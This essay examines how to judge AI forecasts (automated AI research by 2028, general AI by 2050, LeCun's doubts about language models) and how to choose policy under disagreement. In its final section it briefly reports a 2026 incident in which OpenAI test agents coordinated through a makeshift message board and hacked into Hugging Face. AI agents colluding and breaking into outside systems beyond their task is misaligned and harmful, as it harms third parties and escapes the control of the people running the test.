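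In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University proposes that officials ask experts for the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe, as well as its probability. Whatever share the evidence doesn't cover is ignorance. Two experts might both give a 25% chance of catastrophe, but one might put the evidence at 25% for and 75% against, while the other puts it at 0.1% for and 0.3% against, with ignorance making up the remaining 99.6%.

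Officials can use Lohn's questions to learn that the second expert might change their mind completely after a little research, but not to decide what to do in the meantime. Someone with 99.6% ignorance can defend almost any policy, so a government that has to decide now still needs a probability, or at least a range.

### Three claims to test

Past errors suggest judging a forecast by five things: the kind of claim, how far ahead it extends, how soon the forecaster will get feedback, what the forecaster gains from making the claim, and whether people's response could change the outcome. Applying these criteria to three current claims about AI gives quite different results.

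In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 researchers write that some "tentative extrapolations" suggest "months-long AI R&D projects will be automated by mid-2028". The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most of its experts expect general AI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that they were "an off-ramp" on the highway to it.

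| | Research projects automated by mid-2028 | General AI by 2050 | Language models can't reach human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Date from a trend, with no probability | Median date, if it happens before 2100 | Impossibility claim about one method |
| Horizon | Less than two years | 24 years | None stated |
| Feedback | Frequent | Little about the date itself | Only if sceptics name specific failures in advance |
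| Incentives | Some authors work for AI companies | Little reward for accuracy so far ahead | LeCun has backed a rival approach |
| Could a response change it? | Yes, if companies or governments slow the work | Yes | Yes, if investors abandon language models |

#### Research projects by mid-2028

METR's measurements allow a rough check of this date. In May 2026, METR estimated that AI systems could complete tasks that take people 3 hours 6 minutes with 80% reliability. A two-month project takes about 330 working hours, which is 6.7 doublings longer. If task length keeps doubling every 4.2 months, as it has recently, it will reach two months in September 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will reach two months in spring 2030. Mid-2028 is therefore plausible if the recent pace continues, especially if people accept lower reliability.

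Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to take the date seriously. But some have overestimated how much AI helps with real work, and "automated" could mean either that a system completes such a project in a test or that companies no longer assign people to such projects. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that success on benchmarks may not translate into productivity, and note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's researchers can complete. Their co-author Geoffrey Hinton confused success in tests with the replacement of workers when he predicted the end of radiology.

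Companies can observe the second kind of automation directly. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic measured this itself, and it benefits if investors expect rapid progress. Some of the paper's authors also work for OpenAI and Anthropic, though the paper asks for more oversight of both companies.

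Other forecasters keep changing their dates. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his estimate later, but his group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its estimate earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the group's November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

An intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less, is a further claim. Chan and colleagues think automated research could cause one if the automated researchers improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They measure this balance with a number, *r*, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Central estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, with large uncertainties. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster in about a year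 and a half. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. AI could therefore automate long research projects on schedule without causing an intelligence explosion.

#### General AI by 2050

The 2050 date is a weaker prediction than it sounds because it assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held all these views would give general AI a 20% chance by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25) and a 40% chance by 2050, and would not reach 50% until about 2057.

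The panel's definition of general AI is also demanding. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. AI could automate long research projects in 2028 and still fail this test for years, so both dates could be right.

The experts also made a forecast that can be checked much sooner. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from METR's estimate in May 2026, so AI would get there by early 2027 even at the slower rate. If it does, the experts will have underestimated progress again, and people should give more weight to dates for general AI before 2050. We can't say how much more, because nobody knows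 how long AI will take to get from eight-hour software tasks to every office job.

The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five types of expert and found that all had moved their AGI forecasts earlier in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable.

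#### The limits of language models

LeCun's claim is about one method, like Rutherford's about protons and Dreyfus's about hand-written rules. Even if he is right about language models, human-level AI could still come soon by another route. He is an expert, but he also has a commercial interest in the claim, because he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that is pursuing such a route.

It is also unclear what would prove LeCun wrong. Developers now train language models by having them attempt math and programming problems and learn from which attempts succeed. If a system trained mostly this way reached human level, LeCun's critics would say a language model had done it, and his supporters could say it was no longer just a language model. Dreyfus's defenders had a similar argument over what he meant by "digital computer".

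A question from Yudkowsky would make such claims easier to test. He asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other predicted that no system would reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which require a reader to work out what a pronoun refers to. That forecast seems to have come true, but only just, since a system scored 90% in the summer of 2019. If LeCun named tasks that language models would still fail in two years, others could check his claim against the results.

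### Choices that suit several forecasts

Governments can act before settling these disputes. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

The time needed to prepare matters as much as the expected date. Russell writes that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The median expert's answers imply a 20% chance of general AI by 2039. A government that needs ten years to build a safeguard would have to start by 2029 to be ready for that possibility, even if the forecast for mid-2028 proves far too early.

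Some measures make sense under almost any forecast about AI. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how much of their research is automated, which would also help show whose forecasts are right. They also recommend better medical countermeasures against biological attacks, some of which would be useful in a natural pandemic.

A rough calculation can show which policies the disagreement about risk affects. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $100 million and prevents 1% of that harm is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A halt to development that costs $1 trillion and prevents half the harm is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 12% should therefore both support the rule and oppose the halt. They would disagree about measures that become worthwhile at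 a risk between 0.4% and 12%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much harm a policy would prevent. The calculation also stops being useful if someone counts the loss of every future generation, because the harm is then so large that even a tiny probability justifies almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

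Governments can also decide in advance what would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% is about half the second threshold, though it covers one company and uses a different measure. An agreed threshold could serve as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thinks we lack, but only if officials have also agreed what to do when AI reaches it.

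### Warnings that others can judge later

A warning about AI, like one about an epidemic, may prompt people to act in ways that keep it from coming true. It should therefore come with two forecasts, one that assumes people respond and one that assumes they don't.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tasks. Many of them coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A researcher who expects more such incidents might publish this warning: "If AI companies keep running these tests on systems that can reach the internet, agents have a 60% chance of breaking into another outside organisation by the end of 2027. If companies isolate the tests, the chance is 10%."

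If companies isolate their tests and nothing happens, the 10% forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.01 and the 60% forecast goes untested. If they change nothing and nothing happens, the 60% forecast scores 0.36, and the researcher can't claim that the warning prevented the harm. One result would be weak evidence, but fifty such forecasts would start to show whether the researcher's probabilities are reliable. If some companies isolated their tests and others didn't, comparing them would also help show whether isolation works.

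Being right about smaller incidents can't prove that someone is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on existential risk. But someone who warns of a disaster usually expects certain things to happen first, and if those keep failing to happen, others have reason to doubt the warning.

The researcher should also define what counts as isolation and as a break-in, and name someone independent to decide whether each occurred. Otherwise people could dispute afterwards which forecast applied, as with Georgia's COVID-19 restrictions.
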